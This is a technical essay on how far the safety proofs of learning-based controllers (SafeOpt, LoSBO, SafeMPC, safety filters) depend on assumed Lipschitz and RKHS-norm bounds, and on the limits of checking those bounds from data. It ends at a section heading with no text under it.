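# Verifying the safety guarantees of learning controllers that rest on assumed model bounds

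## What the safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A learning controller is a program that steers a physical system and uses data from that system to change its model of it or its control rule. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a quadrotor, a car or a chemical works. The plant must meet constraints at all times, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle or a maximum temperature. Unlike a conventional controller, which keeps to behaviour its designers have tested, a learning controller improves by moving on to behaviour nobody has tested, so its designers would like a proof in advance that the constraints will hold both during and after learning.

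In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) review ten years of work on joining machine learning to control theory, and they point out that its stability guarantees are valid only under their respective assumptions. Guarantees that a controller will satisfy its constraints are conditional in the same way. The assumptions usually include a number that nobody has measured directly, such as a limit on how fast the plant's response can change from one input to the next. If that number is wrong, the constraints may be violated in deployment.

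### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Suppose an engineer is tuning a controller's gain and has run the plant at gains of 1.0 and 1.2 without trouble. Without further assumptions, those two runs are compatible with any behaviour at 1.1 or 1.3. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the search for good and safe settings "hopeless" without assumptions about the unknown function. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, reach the same conclusion for controllers that learn how the plant moves. They note that a slight change in the control rule can produce drastically different behaviour in a discontinuous system, and that a controller must generalise to states it has never visited to enlarge the region of safe operation.

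Learning starts from two kinds of assumption. The first is that the engineer already knows at least one setting, or one simple controller, to be safe. The second is regularity, meaning that similar inputs have similar effects, and the engineer must put a number on it. Schoellig and colleagues showed how much predictions can depend on the regularity assumption by fitting statistical models to the height of a bumpy road, with no measurements along one stretch. A model with the correct periodic structure predicted the missing stretch well, but models with the wrong structure gave biased and overconfident predictions, with no data there to correct them.

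### A limit on slope

The simplest regularity assumption is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how steep a function can be. Within a stated region, the function's output changes by at most a number L times the change in its input, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′), where d measures the distance between two inputs.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, build an algorithm called LoSBO whose safety rests on this bound and on a limit to the measurement noise. Let x be a controller setting and f(x) the performance of the plant under that setting. The constraint is that f(x) must never fall below a threshold h. The engineer tries x and takes a reading y, which differs from f(x) by at most E. An untried setting x′ then joins the safe set, the collection of settings that the method has concluded will respect the constraint, if

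y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof starts from a reading y at x. Noise can have raised the reading by at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E. Moving from x to x′ can lower the function by at most L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x′). The rule admits x′ only when this lower bound is at least h. By induction, no trial breaks the constraint, because the settings in the initial safe set are safe by assumption, every later member has passed this test, and the algorithm tries only members of the current safe set. Fiedler and colleagues remark that the argument was already well known in system identification, the branch of control engineering that infers models from measurements.

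The guarantee can fail if the assumed L is too small. With a threshold of 0, a reading of 1.0 and noise of at most 0.1, the true value at the tried setting is at least 0.9. If L is assumed to be 2, the function falls by at most 2 per unit of distance and stays at or above 0 within a distance of 0.45, so every setting in that range enters the safe set. But if the true L is 4, the function can fall by 1.8 over that distance and reach −0.9, below the threshold.

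With L = 4, the rule would have admitted settings only up to a distance of 0.225. If the engineer is tuning a single gain, half of the declared range therefore has no guarantee; with two gains and Euclidean distance, three quarters of the declared disc has none. The function need not fall below zero in that zone, because L describes the steepest slope in the whole region and the function may be quite flat near x. A wrong bound therefore removes the guarantee without necessarily causing a violation, which is one reason it can go unnoticed. LoSBO also adds settings to its safe set at each round and never removes any, so a setting admitted in error stays in regardless of later readings nearby.

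### Tuning controller settings: SafeOpt

LoSBO is a recent variant of SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Both are safe Bayesian optimisation methods, which try to find the best input to an unknown function in few trials. They use a statistical model to choose each trial and a rule to exclude unsafe ones. In control, the inputs are the adjustable settings of a controller whose structure is fixed, and a trial means running the plant with those settings for a while. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and on data from spinal cord stimulation in rats, and others have since applied such methods to robots and to deep brain stimulation.

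The statistical model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every input. Its main component is a kernel k(x, x′), a function that sets how similar the values at two inputs should be. The uncertainty σ is small near past trials and returns to its starting value far from them. SafeOpt combines μ and σ into a confidence band, μ(x) ± βσ(x), and uses the band's lower edge in place of LoSBO's y − E. A setting x′ counts as safe if, for some setting x already in the safe set, the lower edge at x minus L·d(x, x′) is at least h. SafeOpt next tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might help enlarge the safe set.

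Everything then hangs on β, the multiplier that decides how wide the band must be to contain the true function. In the form most common in analyses of SafeOpt, as Fiedler and colleagues set it out, the multiplier is

β = ‖f‖ + R·√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the noise, γ measures the most information the trials so far could have yielded, and δ is the failure probability the user will accept. The first term, ‖f‖, is the norm of the unknown function f in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that belongs to a given kernel. The norm measures how large and how irregular a function is relative to that kernel. Because f is unknown, its norm is too, and the user has to substitute an assumed upper limit B.

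A two-point example shows how the norm limits sharp changes in a function. Let the kernel equal 1 when its two arguments coincide, and let ρ be its value for two particular settings. A function that is +1 at one setting and −1 at the other must have a norm of at least √(2/(1 − ρ)). This minimum is 2 if the settings are only loosely related, with ρ = 0.5, but 10 if the kernel treats them as near neighbours, with ρ = 0.98. An engineer who assumes B = 2 has therefore in effect ruled out such sharp reversals between neighbours.

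B is an additive term in β, so if the true norm is 10 and the user enters 2.5, the band is too narrow by 7.5σ on each side at every input. Further trials shrink σ but do not correct β. A surprising reading does not widen the band either, because while the kernel stays fixed, σ and γ depend on where the trials took place and not on what they returned. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, setting B too low led to unsafe trials in far more runs than δ allowed.

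Choosing a huge B to be cautious does not work well either, because the band becomes so wide that no new setting ever qualifies. It is also unclear which values would be cautious. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on such a limit.

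SafeOpt uses two assumed numbers, B for the width of the band and L for the step to untried settings. Sui and colleagues point out that the band alone can certify settings without L, and a version of this kind, whose safety depends on B, became popular in robotics. LoSBO instead uses the Gaussian process only to choose promising trials, so a wrong B may slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. Its safety depends on L and the noise limit. This seems a good trade where an engineer can say something about slopes, which is more often possible than saying something about B, but L is also unmeasured.

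### Planning with a bounded model error

Tuning gives each run of the plant one score. A controller that must satisfy constraints at every moment needs to predict where the plant will go next. It starts from a nominal model, the equations or simulator that the designers already have. It then learns the model error, the difference between what the plant does and what the nominal model predicts, as a function of state and input. The state is the list of quantities, such as position and speed, that describes the plant at one moment.

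Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, give a clear example, which they call SafeMPC. Model predictive control means planning a short sequence of inputs, applying the first and then planning again. Koller and colleagues model the error g with a Gaussian process and assume that its RKHS norm is at most a number B_g. Since g is unknown, they predict a region for the next state, in the shape of an ellipsoid, instead of a point. For a state at distance r from the centre of the current region, the allowance for error in each coordinate is

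βσ + ½·L_∇·r² + L_g·r.

β depends on B_g, just as it depends on B in SafeOpt. L_g is a Lipschitz bound on the model error, and it accounts for the controller evaluating the learned error only at the centre of the region. L_∇ bounds how fast the slope of the nominal model changes. The designers can calculate L_∇, unlike the other two, because they have the nominal model.

Each region is predicted from the one before it, so the allowance accumulates along the plan. The controller accepts a plan only if every region lies inside the constraints and the last one lies inside a small set where a simple backup controller is known to keep the plant safe. If it finds no such plan at the next step, it continues with the old one and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. Koller and colleagues prove that the plant is then "δ-safe", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ it meets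 all constraints at all times. But if B_g is too small, the predicted ellipsoids are too thin, and the plant can leave them while every check inside the controller still passes.

Caution can also slow exploration. In Koller and colleagues' simulated pendulum, exploration worked best with four-step plans and slowed with five-step plans because the uncertainty at the end of the plan had grown so large. Designers therefore have an incentive to prefer small bounds.

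Berkenkamp and colleagues also need a Lipschitz bound to check their Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must decrease at every step for the plant to settle at its target. A computer cannot check infinitely many states, so they check a grid and require an extra margin of decrease at each grid point to cover the states in between. The margin is the grid spacing times a constant that multiplies together the Lipschitz bounds of the Lyapunov function, the plant and the control rule. If the bound for the plant is too low, every grid point can pass the check even though the Lyapunov function increases somewhere between them.

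### Overriding a learned policy near the edge

With a safety filter, the learned control rule, or policy, can come from anywhere and needs no proof of its own. The filter checks each input the policy outputs, passes it on if it is safe and otherwise changes it. A safe input must also leave the plant able to stay within its limits later. A car one metre from a wall, for example, may satisfy a minimum distance of half a metre and still be moving too fast to stop in time. The filter must therefore keep the plant inside an invariant set, which is a set of states where the plant can always be kept once it is inside.

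Schoellig and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this. Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set beforehand, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey of the field, describes how the policy may then learn freely in the interior of the safe set, while a safe policy takes over at the boundary. A control barrier function b is positive or zero on the safe set, and the filter considers the inputs for which b does not fall too fast in the next step and picks the one closest to the proposed input. A predictive safety filter looks for a backup plan instead of computing a large set.

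*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposed a filter of this last type. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of inputs that leads into a set of states already known to be safe and whose first input is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. If such a sequence can start with exactly the proposed input, the filter applies that input unchanged. If no such sequence exists, the filter continues with the rest of the previous one.

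All three need a prediction of the next state, and the bound limits how wrong that prediction can be. The robust versions combine model error and outside disturbances into one term and assume that it stays within a set of stated size. Reachability analysis plans for the worst case in that set, a barrier filter includes the worst case in its condition, and a predictive filter tightens the constraints to leave room for it. Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid Lipschitz-based estimates of the prediction error, which they say can be prohibitively large, but they still need a bound on the error. Theirs is a tube around the plan that contains the true path with a stated probability. A bound that is somewhat too small may do no harm in the middle of the safe set, but at the edge the bound determines the last moment at which the filter can still act.

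### Three claims behind one guarantee

When someone states that a learning controller is "provably safe", they are making three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the proof is correct, meaning that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Mathematicians can check this without examining the plant. The check takes a minute for LoSBO but longer for SafeMPC, because the SafeMPC proof uses several approximations and a confidence band from the earlier paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues.

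The guarantee also assumes that the bound is true. This is a claim about the plant, so checking the proof cannot verify it. In the worked example, the proof and the arithmetic are correct, but the assumed L is 2 and the true L is 4.

The remaining claim is that the software and sensors match the mathematics. Suppose that L is 2, but a worn sensor errs by 0.3 instead of 0.1. A reading of 1.0 may then come from a true value of 0.7, and at a distance of 0.45 the function can reach −0.2. Software also departs from the theorems, sometimes by choice. The multiplier β that the theory requires is often inconveniently large, and both Berkenkamp and colleagues and Koller and colleagues set it to 2 in their experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a high-probability statement for each state separately, not for all states together. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every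 implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of used a shortcut like this and so lost the theoretical guarantee. Those implementations did not use B in their calculations, so even a correct value for it would have made no difference.

The failure probability δ accounts for unlucky noise but not for the chance that the assumed bound B is wrong. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, the probability in these confidence bands refers to the process that generates the data, while the unknown function is fixed. A theorem with δ = 0.01 therefore limits the probability of failure to 1% only if B is correct. If an engineer thinks there is a one in five chance that B is too small, an estimate that must come from outside the theorem, the limit rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%, because the theorem guarantees nothing when B is wrong.

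The guarantee for LoSBO contains no δ. Fiedler and colleagues describe it as deterministic, which is accurate if the bounds L and E hold. In the worked example, the certificate for the setting at distance 0.45 makes no allowance for failure, yet the setting's true value may be −0.9.

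## Mathematical limits on what data can show about a bound

An engineer can test an assumed bound by measuring the plant. Two measurements can be enough to prove that a Lipschitz bound is too small, but no finite number can prove that it is large enough, because the plant may be steeper somewhere between the measured points.

### Comparing pairs of observations

Suppose the engineer has readings y and y′ at settings x and x′, and each reading differs from the true value by at most E. If L is a valid bound, the true values differ by at most L·d(x, x′), and noise can add at most E at each end. So if

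|y − y′| > L·d(x, x′) + 2E,

then L and E cannot both be right. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, run this test on every pair of observations before their program certifies a robot's plan, comparing each coordinate of the model error separately. A single violating pair makes the program refuse the certificate.

In the earlier LoSBO example, the assumed L was 2, the true L was 4 and the noise was at most 0.1. Suppose the reading at one point is 1.0, the true value there is 0.9, and the function falls from that point at its steepest slope. At a distance of 0.2, the true value is 0.1, still above the threshold of 0. If the reading there is also 0.1, the two readings differ by 0.9, but the assumed L and noise bound allow a difference of at most 0.6. The engineer has learned that the assumed L is too small without breaking the constraint. But if LoSBO's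 next trial is at the edge of the range it declared safe, the engineer learns this only after the plant has broken the constraint.

A failed test does not show whether L or the noise limit is wrong. With readings of 1.0 and 0.1, L must be at least 3.5 if the noise limit is right, but L = 2 would also fit the readings if the noise limit were 0.25.

Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest L that the data allow. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) computes this value for data whose inputs are also noisy. For each pair of data points, the method subtracts twice the output noise from the difference in output, then divides by the sum of the distance between the inputs and twice the input noise. The largest result over all pairs is a lower bound on L. New data can raise this bound but never reduce it, and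 the data give no upper bound.

If every pair passes, no other test can refute L from the same readings, because at least one function satisfies the bound and fits them all. At each x, this function's value is the smallest of the numbers yᵢ + E + L·d(x, xᵢ) over all readings i. Its rate of change never exceeds L, and it lies within E of every reading. Other functions that are far steeper between the readings fit them equally well. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, a bound about 32 times too small passed the test.

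The term "validated" can be misleading. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) calls assumptions "validated" when at least one function is consistent with both the assumptions and the data, though it acknowledges that one can only check whether the data invalidate them. Engineers should therefore read a "validated" Lipschitz constant in a test report as one that has not yet been refuted. *Lipschitz constants in experimental optimization* (2016) recommends checking every pair of measurements, but states that there is no general way to prove such a bound for a function known only through experiments.

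The pairwise test needs a hard limit on the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, any reading is possible, so data can refute a bound only with some probability. For this case, Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, constructs a number that lies below the true Lipschitz constant with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Keslin notes that data cannot supply an upper limit unless they include every point, because the constant is the steepest slope in the whole space.

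Keslin also proves that the statistical test rejects any L below the true one with a probability that approaches 1 as randomly placed samples accumulate. However, no finite number of samples allows an engineer to conclude that a bound the test has not rejected is true. A learning controller also does not sample at random across the region. It stays inside its safe set, and the steep drop that would refute L may lie outside.

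Theorems about unlimited data also depend on the assumed bound. In *Lipschitz Interpolation*, Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023) study a method that predicts a function from the upper and lower limits that L implies around each reading. They prove that its predictions converge to the true function as samples fill the region, if the user's L is at least the true Lipschitz constant.

These limits all arise because the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) points out that a single pair of points can make this constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. The paper uses an average slope instead, which suits the learning problems it studies. An average does not help with a constraint that must hold at every moment, because the plant may pass through the one steep place.

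### Two plants that fit the same data

Huang, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about plans that concerns the gap between measured points. In their setting, a robot is about to carry out a fixed sequence of inputs, such as a short burst of actions from a learned policy. The engineer has a nominal model and a finite set of observed transitions, each recording a state, an input and the state that followed. A certifier is a program that takes the plan, the model and the data and returns either no result or a tube, a set for each time step that should contain the robot's state. If the tube avoids every obstacle, the plan gets a safety certificate. The certifier is sound if the tube contains the true path for every plant that fits the data.

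The proof constructs two plants that no certifier can tell apart:

1. Choose any smooth model error that fits the observations, add it to the nominal model and follow the plan. This gives a path through the space of states and inputs.
2. Find a step at which the path passes through a small ball that contains no observation and no other point of the path.
3. Take a smooth bump that equals 1 at the path's point in the ball and 0 outside the ball. Add a times this bump to one coordinate of the model error to make one plant, and subtract it to make the other.
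4. Both plants fit the observations exactly as well as before, since they differ only where nobody has measured. A deterministic certifier receives the same information about both and must give the same answer.
5. Run the plan on each plant. The two paths coincide until they reach the ball, and one step later they are 2a apart in the chosen coordinate.

A tube that contains both paths must be at least 2a wide at that point, and the data place no limit on a. Theorem 1 follows from this. If the certifier is to be sound for every plant that fits the data, and the plan crosses such a ball, the certifier must either abstain or return a tube of infinite width. The chosen coordinate must be one that matters for safety. More data elsewhere would not change this result, and although more data nearby would shrink the ball, a bump in a smaller ball can be just as tall if its sides are steeper.

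A limit on slope therefore limits the bump. If the model error is otherwise flat near the path and L is 2, a bump inside a ball of radius 0.1 can rise to 0.2 at most. Theorem 2 deals with model errors whose size, slope and curvature all have known limits. It proves that the half-width of any sound tube at the end of the plan is at least

a·G − C·a²

for every a up to a maximum that one can calculate. G is the factor by which the rest of the plan enlarges a small difference between two states, and C allows for curvature in the plant. For a plant whose steps are linear, C is zero. Suppose that a is 1 centimetre, that each step enlarges a difference by 10% and that 20 steps remain. G is then about 6.7, and the two plants finish some 13 centimetres apart, so no sound tube can be narrower than that.

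This forced width can be small. For a simulated vehicle with six state variables, Huang and colleagues calculated it for all 64 combinations of time step and coordinate that met the theorem's conditions. The half-width was always positive but below 0.04. Nearby data also help much more under an assumed limit on curvature. When that limit is what restricts the bump, halving the radius of the empty ball cuts the tallest possible bump to a quarter of its height.

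Huang and colleagues call the combined result a trilemma. When a plan reaches a place with no data nearby, a certifier can have at most two of these properties: soundness for every plant in its stated scope, a tube of finite width, and no reliance on assumptions about the model error away from the data. SafeMPC and similar methods rely on such assumptions, so their guarantees are conditional. A method that fits an error margin to past observations and applies it everywhere keeps its tube narrow, but it is not sound for all the plants that fit the data. A program that rejects every such plan is sound and needs no assumptions, but it has no practical use.

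The theorems are about plans fixed in advance, whereas real controllers use feedback, but feedback could not prevent the two paths from splitting. Until that step, both plants have passed through the same states, so a controller would have given them the same inputs. Feedback could reduce the difference between the paths later on. A more serious restriction is that the theorems consider only data consisting of isolated transitions. They do not cover evidence from watching the same plan succeed many times on the same plant, although a guarantee based on that evidence requires assuming that future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

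### The same limit for the RKHS norm

SafeOpt and SafeMPC depend on an assumed upper limit B for the RKHS norm of an unknown function f. Here too, data supply only a lower limit. Of all the functions in the space that pass through a set of noise-free readings, the interpolant has the smallest norm, and a computer can calculate both. Since f also passes through the readings, its norm cannot be smaller than the interpolant's.

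Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, set out the geometry behind this. If s is the interpolant, then

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

The first term on the right is computable. The function f − s in the second term is zero at every measured point, so its norm can take any value without changing any measurement. This function plays the same role as the bump in Huang and colleagues' proof.

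The minimum norms in the earlier two-point example are norms of interpolants, functions that pass through both readings. Readings of +1 and −1 at closely related settings gave a minimum of 10, which rules out an assumed B of 2.5. The same readings at loosely related settings gave a minimum of 2, which doesn't rule out that B, even though the true norm may be 10 or 1,000.

Adding data points never decreases the interpolant's norm. The norm never exceeds ‖f‖ if f belongs to the space, but it grows without limit as the points fill the region if f does not. Having f outside the space is worse for the user than choosing a B that is too small, because f then has no finite norm and no value of B makes the theorem apply.

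Wenzel and colleagues write that such growth is easy to detect. That seems optimistic when data are limited, because an engineer sees only part of a rising curve, and a function with a large but finite norm also produces a rising curve. Their setting is also free of noise, and noise can greatly increase the interpolant's norm. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and two readings at very close settings, where the kernel value ρ is 0.9998, come out as +0.1 and −0.1. The interpolant through them has a norm of 10, all of it due to noise. Wenzel and colleagues mainly propose an estimator meant to equal or exceed the true norm, but it relies on a further assumption about how smooth f is.

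### What a limit on curvature adds

Data can confirm a Lipschitz bound if the engineer also assumes a limit on how fast the slope changes. Suppose a function of one variable is measured without noise at points a distance h apart, and its slope changes by at most K per unit of distance. Between two neighbouring points, the true slope equals the measured average slope at least once, and differs from it by at most K·h elsewhere. The Lipschitz constant L therefore cannot exceed the largest measured slope plus K·h. If the largest measured slope is 1.8, the spacing is 0.05 and K is 10, then 2.3 is a valid bound.

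K is now the unmeasured number, and the same objection applies to it, since measurements can miss a tight bend as easily as a steep slope. According to *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026), a guaranteed upper bound on smoothness is intractable without a further assumption of this sort. Assuming K instead of L is still worthwhile where K is easier to know, as in the paper's example of a motor, whose maximum torque limits a second derivative.

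Even with K in hand, the number of measurements grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Julien Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, considers noise-free samples from a cube with sides of length M. Any algorithm that must find L to within ε, for every function whose second derivatives stay below K, needs at least

(M·K / 20ε)^d

samples in d dimensions, if one measures distance in the usual Euclidean way. M·K indicates how much the slope can vary across the cube. To find L to within 1% of M·K, the algorithm needs at least 5^d samples. That is only 25 in two dimensions, but 15,625 in six. A quadrotor model with twelve state variables and four inputs has sixteen dimensions, and the minimum there is about 150 billion.

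The factor of 20 comes from the proof, and a tighter proof might show that more samples are needed. It would not change the exponent, because the thesis also describes an algorithm whose required number of samples grows at the same rate. With normally distributed noise and randomly placed samples, the exponent on 1/ε rises from d to d + 4. Halving the error in six dimensions then takes roughly 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 64 times without noise.

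### How much room a hidden error needs

Data are more useful if some L does hold and the engineer wants to know whether the model contains a large error. Suppose L bounds the slope of the model error, and the error reaches a height a at some point. Moving a distance r away can reduce the error by at most L·r, so it stays above zero everywhere within a distance of a/L. A large error therefore extends over a region that random samples have a fair chance of hitting.

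*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) proves a version of this for a plant and a model that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The difference between the plant and the model can then change at a rate of up to 2L, which halves the radius. The paper also measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, so the regions are cubes instead of balls.

Suppose a/L is 0.1 and the states and inputs fill a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A ball of radius 0.1 has a volume of (π³/6) × 0.1⁶, or about 5.2 millionths of the cube. The chance that n independent, uniformly placed samples all miss the ball is (1 − 0.0000052)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of at least one hit requires about 580,000 samples. For the same a/L, the same chance requires 94 samples in two dimensions, about 710 in three, and more than two trillion in twelve.

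The required number of samples rises to 37 million if the error sits in a corner of the cube, because only one sixty-fourth of the ball then lies inside. Noise also raises the number because it can mask the small errors near the edge of the ball. If the noise limit is a tenth of a, only errors above 0.2a are certain to show, so the useful radius shrinks to 0.08 and a ball in the interior requires 2.2 million samples. A regular grid is a better choice if the engineer can place the samples freely. Thirteen points along each axis, or 4.8 million in all, put a sample within 0.1 of every point in the cube, including the corners, so a hit is certain if there is no noise.

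Both schemes are difficult to apply to a physical plant, regardless of the number of trials, because they require trials throughout the cube, including at states and inputs where the plant may break its constraints.

The number of samples needed depends on L, because L sets the ball's radius, a/L. If the true L is twice the assumed one, the ball has half the radius and one sixty-fourth of the volume, and the engineer needs 37 million samples instead of 580,000. If it is four times the assumed one, the engineer needs 2.4 billion. A clean result from 580,000 samples therefore shows that, if L holds, the model probably has no error as large as a. It cannot support L itself, because the samples would most likely miss the kind of narrow spike that would make L false.

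### Contact and switching

For some plants no finite L exists. Aguilar Martín simulated a cart on a track that ends in a wall, where the cart's velocity drops to zero at once. Two states with the cart moving at 1 metre per second can be almost identical, yet in one the next step ends just short of the wall and the cart keeps its speed, while in the other the cart touches the wall and stops. If the states differ by a thousandth of a unit, the slope between them is 1,000, and if they differ by a millionth, it is a million. The same thing happens constantly with robots that walk or grasp objects, and with any plant that jumps to a new state when it switches between modes of operation.

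The volume argument fails here because it divides by L, and no finite L exists when the error can jump. An error that jumps from zero to its full height can occupy an arbitrarily small volume. The argument still holds if only the slope changes abruptly. For example, when an actuator reaches its maximum force, the response stops growing but does not jump, so L remains finite.

Aguilar Martín compared the cart with a model that omits the wall and is otherwise exact. An acceptance test drives the cart with random inputs and passes the model if the model reproduces every observed transition. If a random run touches the wall with probability r, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)^N. With the wall at position 8, only 1.1% of random runs touched it, so a 40-run test would pass the faulty model 63% of the time. A planner using this model drove the cart into the wall in all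 20 episodes and got a return of 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner using the correct model.

The figure of 580,000 samples also comes from the formula (1 − r)^N. In that calculation, the assumed L guaranteed a minimum value for r. With a wall, r has no such minimum because it depends on the wall's position, and how small r is cannot be inferred from runs that never touch the wall.

Aguilar Martín also calculated what the acceptance test could certify if one assumed a finite L. If L was at most 5.77, the test ruled out, with high probability, any error as large as the one the wall causes. But this held only for the part of the space that random runs visit often enough, and only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries to its model fell there. The planner was searching for high rewards, which its model predicted beyond the wall.

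Designers can still declare a separate bound L for each side of a contact, since the cart moves smoothly while it is clear of the wall. The guarantee then depends on knowing where the wall is. Aguilar Martín proves that if every sample has missed the wall, no score computed at the sampled points can distinguish the correct model from one without a wall. The designers would then need prior knowledge or a specification of the plant to know the wall exists.

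## Bounds calculated from physics or from a known function

An engineer who has a correct formula for the function can establish a bound by calculation, whereas measurements can only refute one. The slope of a smooth function between two points never exceeds its largest derivative between them, so an upper bound on the derivative is a valid L everywhere in the region, including places nobody has measured.

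### A pendulum of known minimum length

A weight on a rod of length l swings from a fixed pivot, and θ is the rod's angle from the vertical. Gravity accelerates the weight towards the lowest point by (g/l) sin θ, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The derivative of this term is (g/l) cos θ, which is at most g/l in size because a cosine never exceeds 1 in size. If the rod is at least 0.9 m long, L = 9.81/0.9 = 10.9 per second squared is a valid bound on the derivative at every angle.

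A controller with a nominal model needs a bound on the model error instead. Suppose the model assumes a length of 1 m and the true length lies between 0.9 and 1.1 m. The error is then (g/l − 9.81) sin θ. Without moving the pendulum, the engineer can calculate that the slope of this error is at most 1.09, a tenth of the bound for the whole acceleration.

The calculation still assumes that the rod is rigid, that nothing touches it and that its length is within tolerance. If the rod were 0.8 m long, the slope would reach 12.3. A flexible rod has extra state variables that the formula omits, and if the rod hits a stop, no finite L exists. The calculation also assumes that all the mass sits at the end, which is easy to overlook. A uniform rod with no weight attached swings like an ideal pendulum two thirds as long, so for a 0.9 m rod the slope reaches 16.4. An engineer who measured the length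 perfectly but assumed all the mass was at the end would declare a bound that is a third too low.

Even so, the engineer is better off than before, because they can measure a rod, weigh it and look for obstacles, but they can't measure the steepest slope over all angles.

### Parameters known only to a range

Most plants have more parameters than a pendulum. Huang and colleagues' certifier needs a Lipschitz bound that doesn't come from its data. They suggest deriving the bound from equations of motion with a range for each parameter, or finding it with a computer search called interval global optimisation. Both methods can use interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a range and each operation returns a range that contains every possible result.

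Interval arithmetic always gives a valid bound, but the bound may be very loose. The slope of the pendulum's model error is (g/l) cos θ − 9.81 cos θ, and interval arithmetic treats the two cosines as independent. The first term then ranges over ±10.9 and the second over ±9.81, which gives a bound of 20.7, 19 times too large. If the engineer rewrites the formula as (g/l − 9.81) cos θ, the same arithmetic gives the correct bound of 1.09.

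When no such rewriting is available, the computer can split the region and bound each piece separately. Pieces 0.1 radians wide reduce the bound from 20.7 to about 1.5. Covering a full turn takes 63 such pieces, but dividing six variables the same way would take more than 60 billion. Global optimisation saves work by discarding any piece whose upper bound is below a slope already found elsewhere.

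A calculated bound also holds only within a region. If air drag grows with the square of the speed, its slope grows with the speed, so the engineer can bound the slope only up to some maximum speed. Huang and colleagues' program therefore checks that every predicted set of states stays inside the region where the bound applies, and issues no certificate if one does not.

### Lipschitz bounds of neural networks

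Many learning controllers use a neural network as the policy or as the model of the error. A trained network has a known formula, however long, so a computer can bound its slope. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and passes each result through an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is never more than 1, so a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the norm of its matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a network with N layers,

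L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_N‖.

This product of layer norms takes little compute but is typically loose, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026). Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the same two signals by 0.1 and 10. Both norms are 10, so the product is 100. But each signal comes out at its original scale, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

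Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) point out in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that finding a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. They also warn that automatic differentiation, the usual way to compute a network's slopes, gives no strict upper bound on the constant.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tighter method called LipSDP. If a neuron's slope is always between 0 and 1, and changing its input by p changes its output by q, then q(p − q) ≥ 0. LipSDP gives each neuron's inequality a non-negative weight and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable L for the whole network. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices for which reliable solvers exist. For the two-signal network above, LipSDP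 finds the correct value of 1.

The matrices in the semidefinite program grow with the total number of neurons. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, used a laptop with 16 GB of memory to analyse networks inside a control loop. With 50 neurons per layer, the full semidefinite program worked for 60 layers but ran out of memory at 80. Faster methods that treat one layer at a time still gave a bound at 5,000 layers. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use explicit formulas instead of semidefinite programs and tested them on networks of 100 layers with up to 160 neurons per layer. Xu and Sivaranjani tighten the bound by restricting the inputs to a region. If a ReLU's input stays negative throughout the region, its slope there is zero and the calculation can omit it.

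Other verification tools directly check whether any input in a given set can push a network's output outside a given range. The test problems reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) included a control network with 275 parameters, aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 each and an image classifier with 138 million.

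### The network is not the plant

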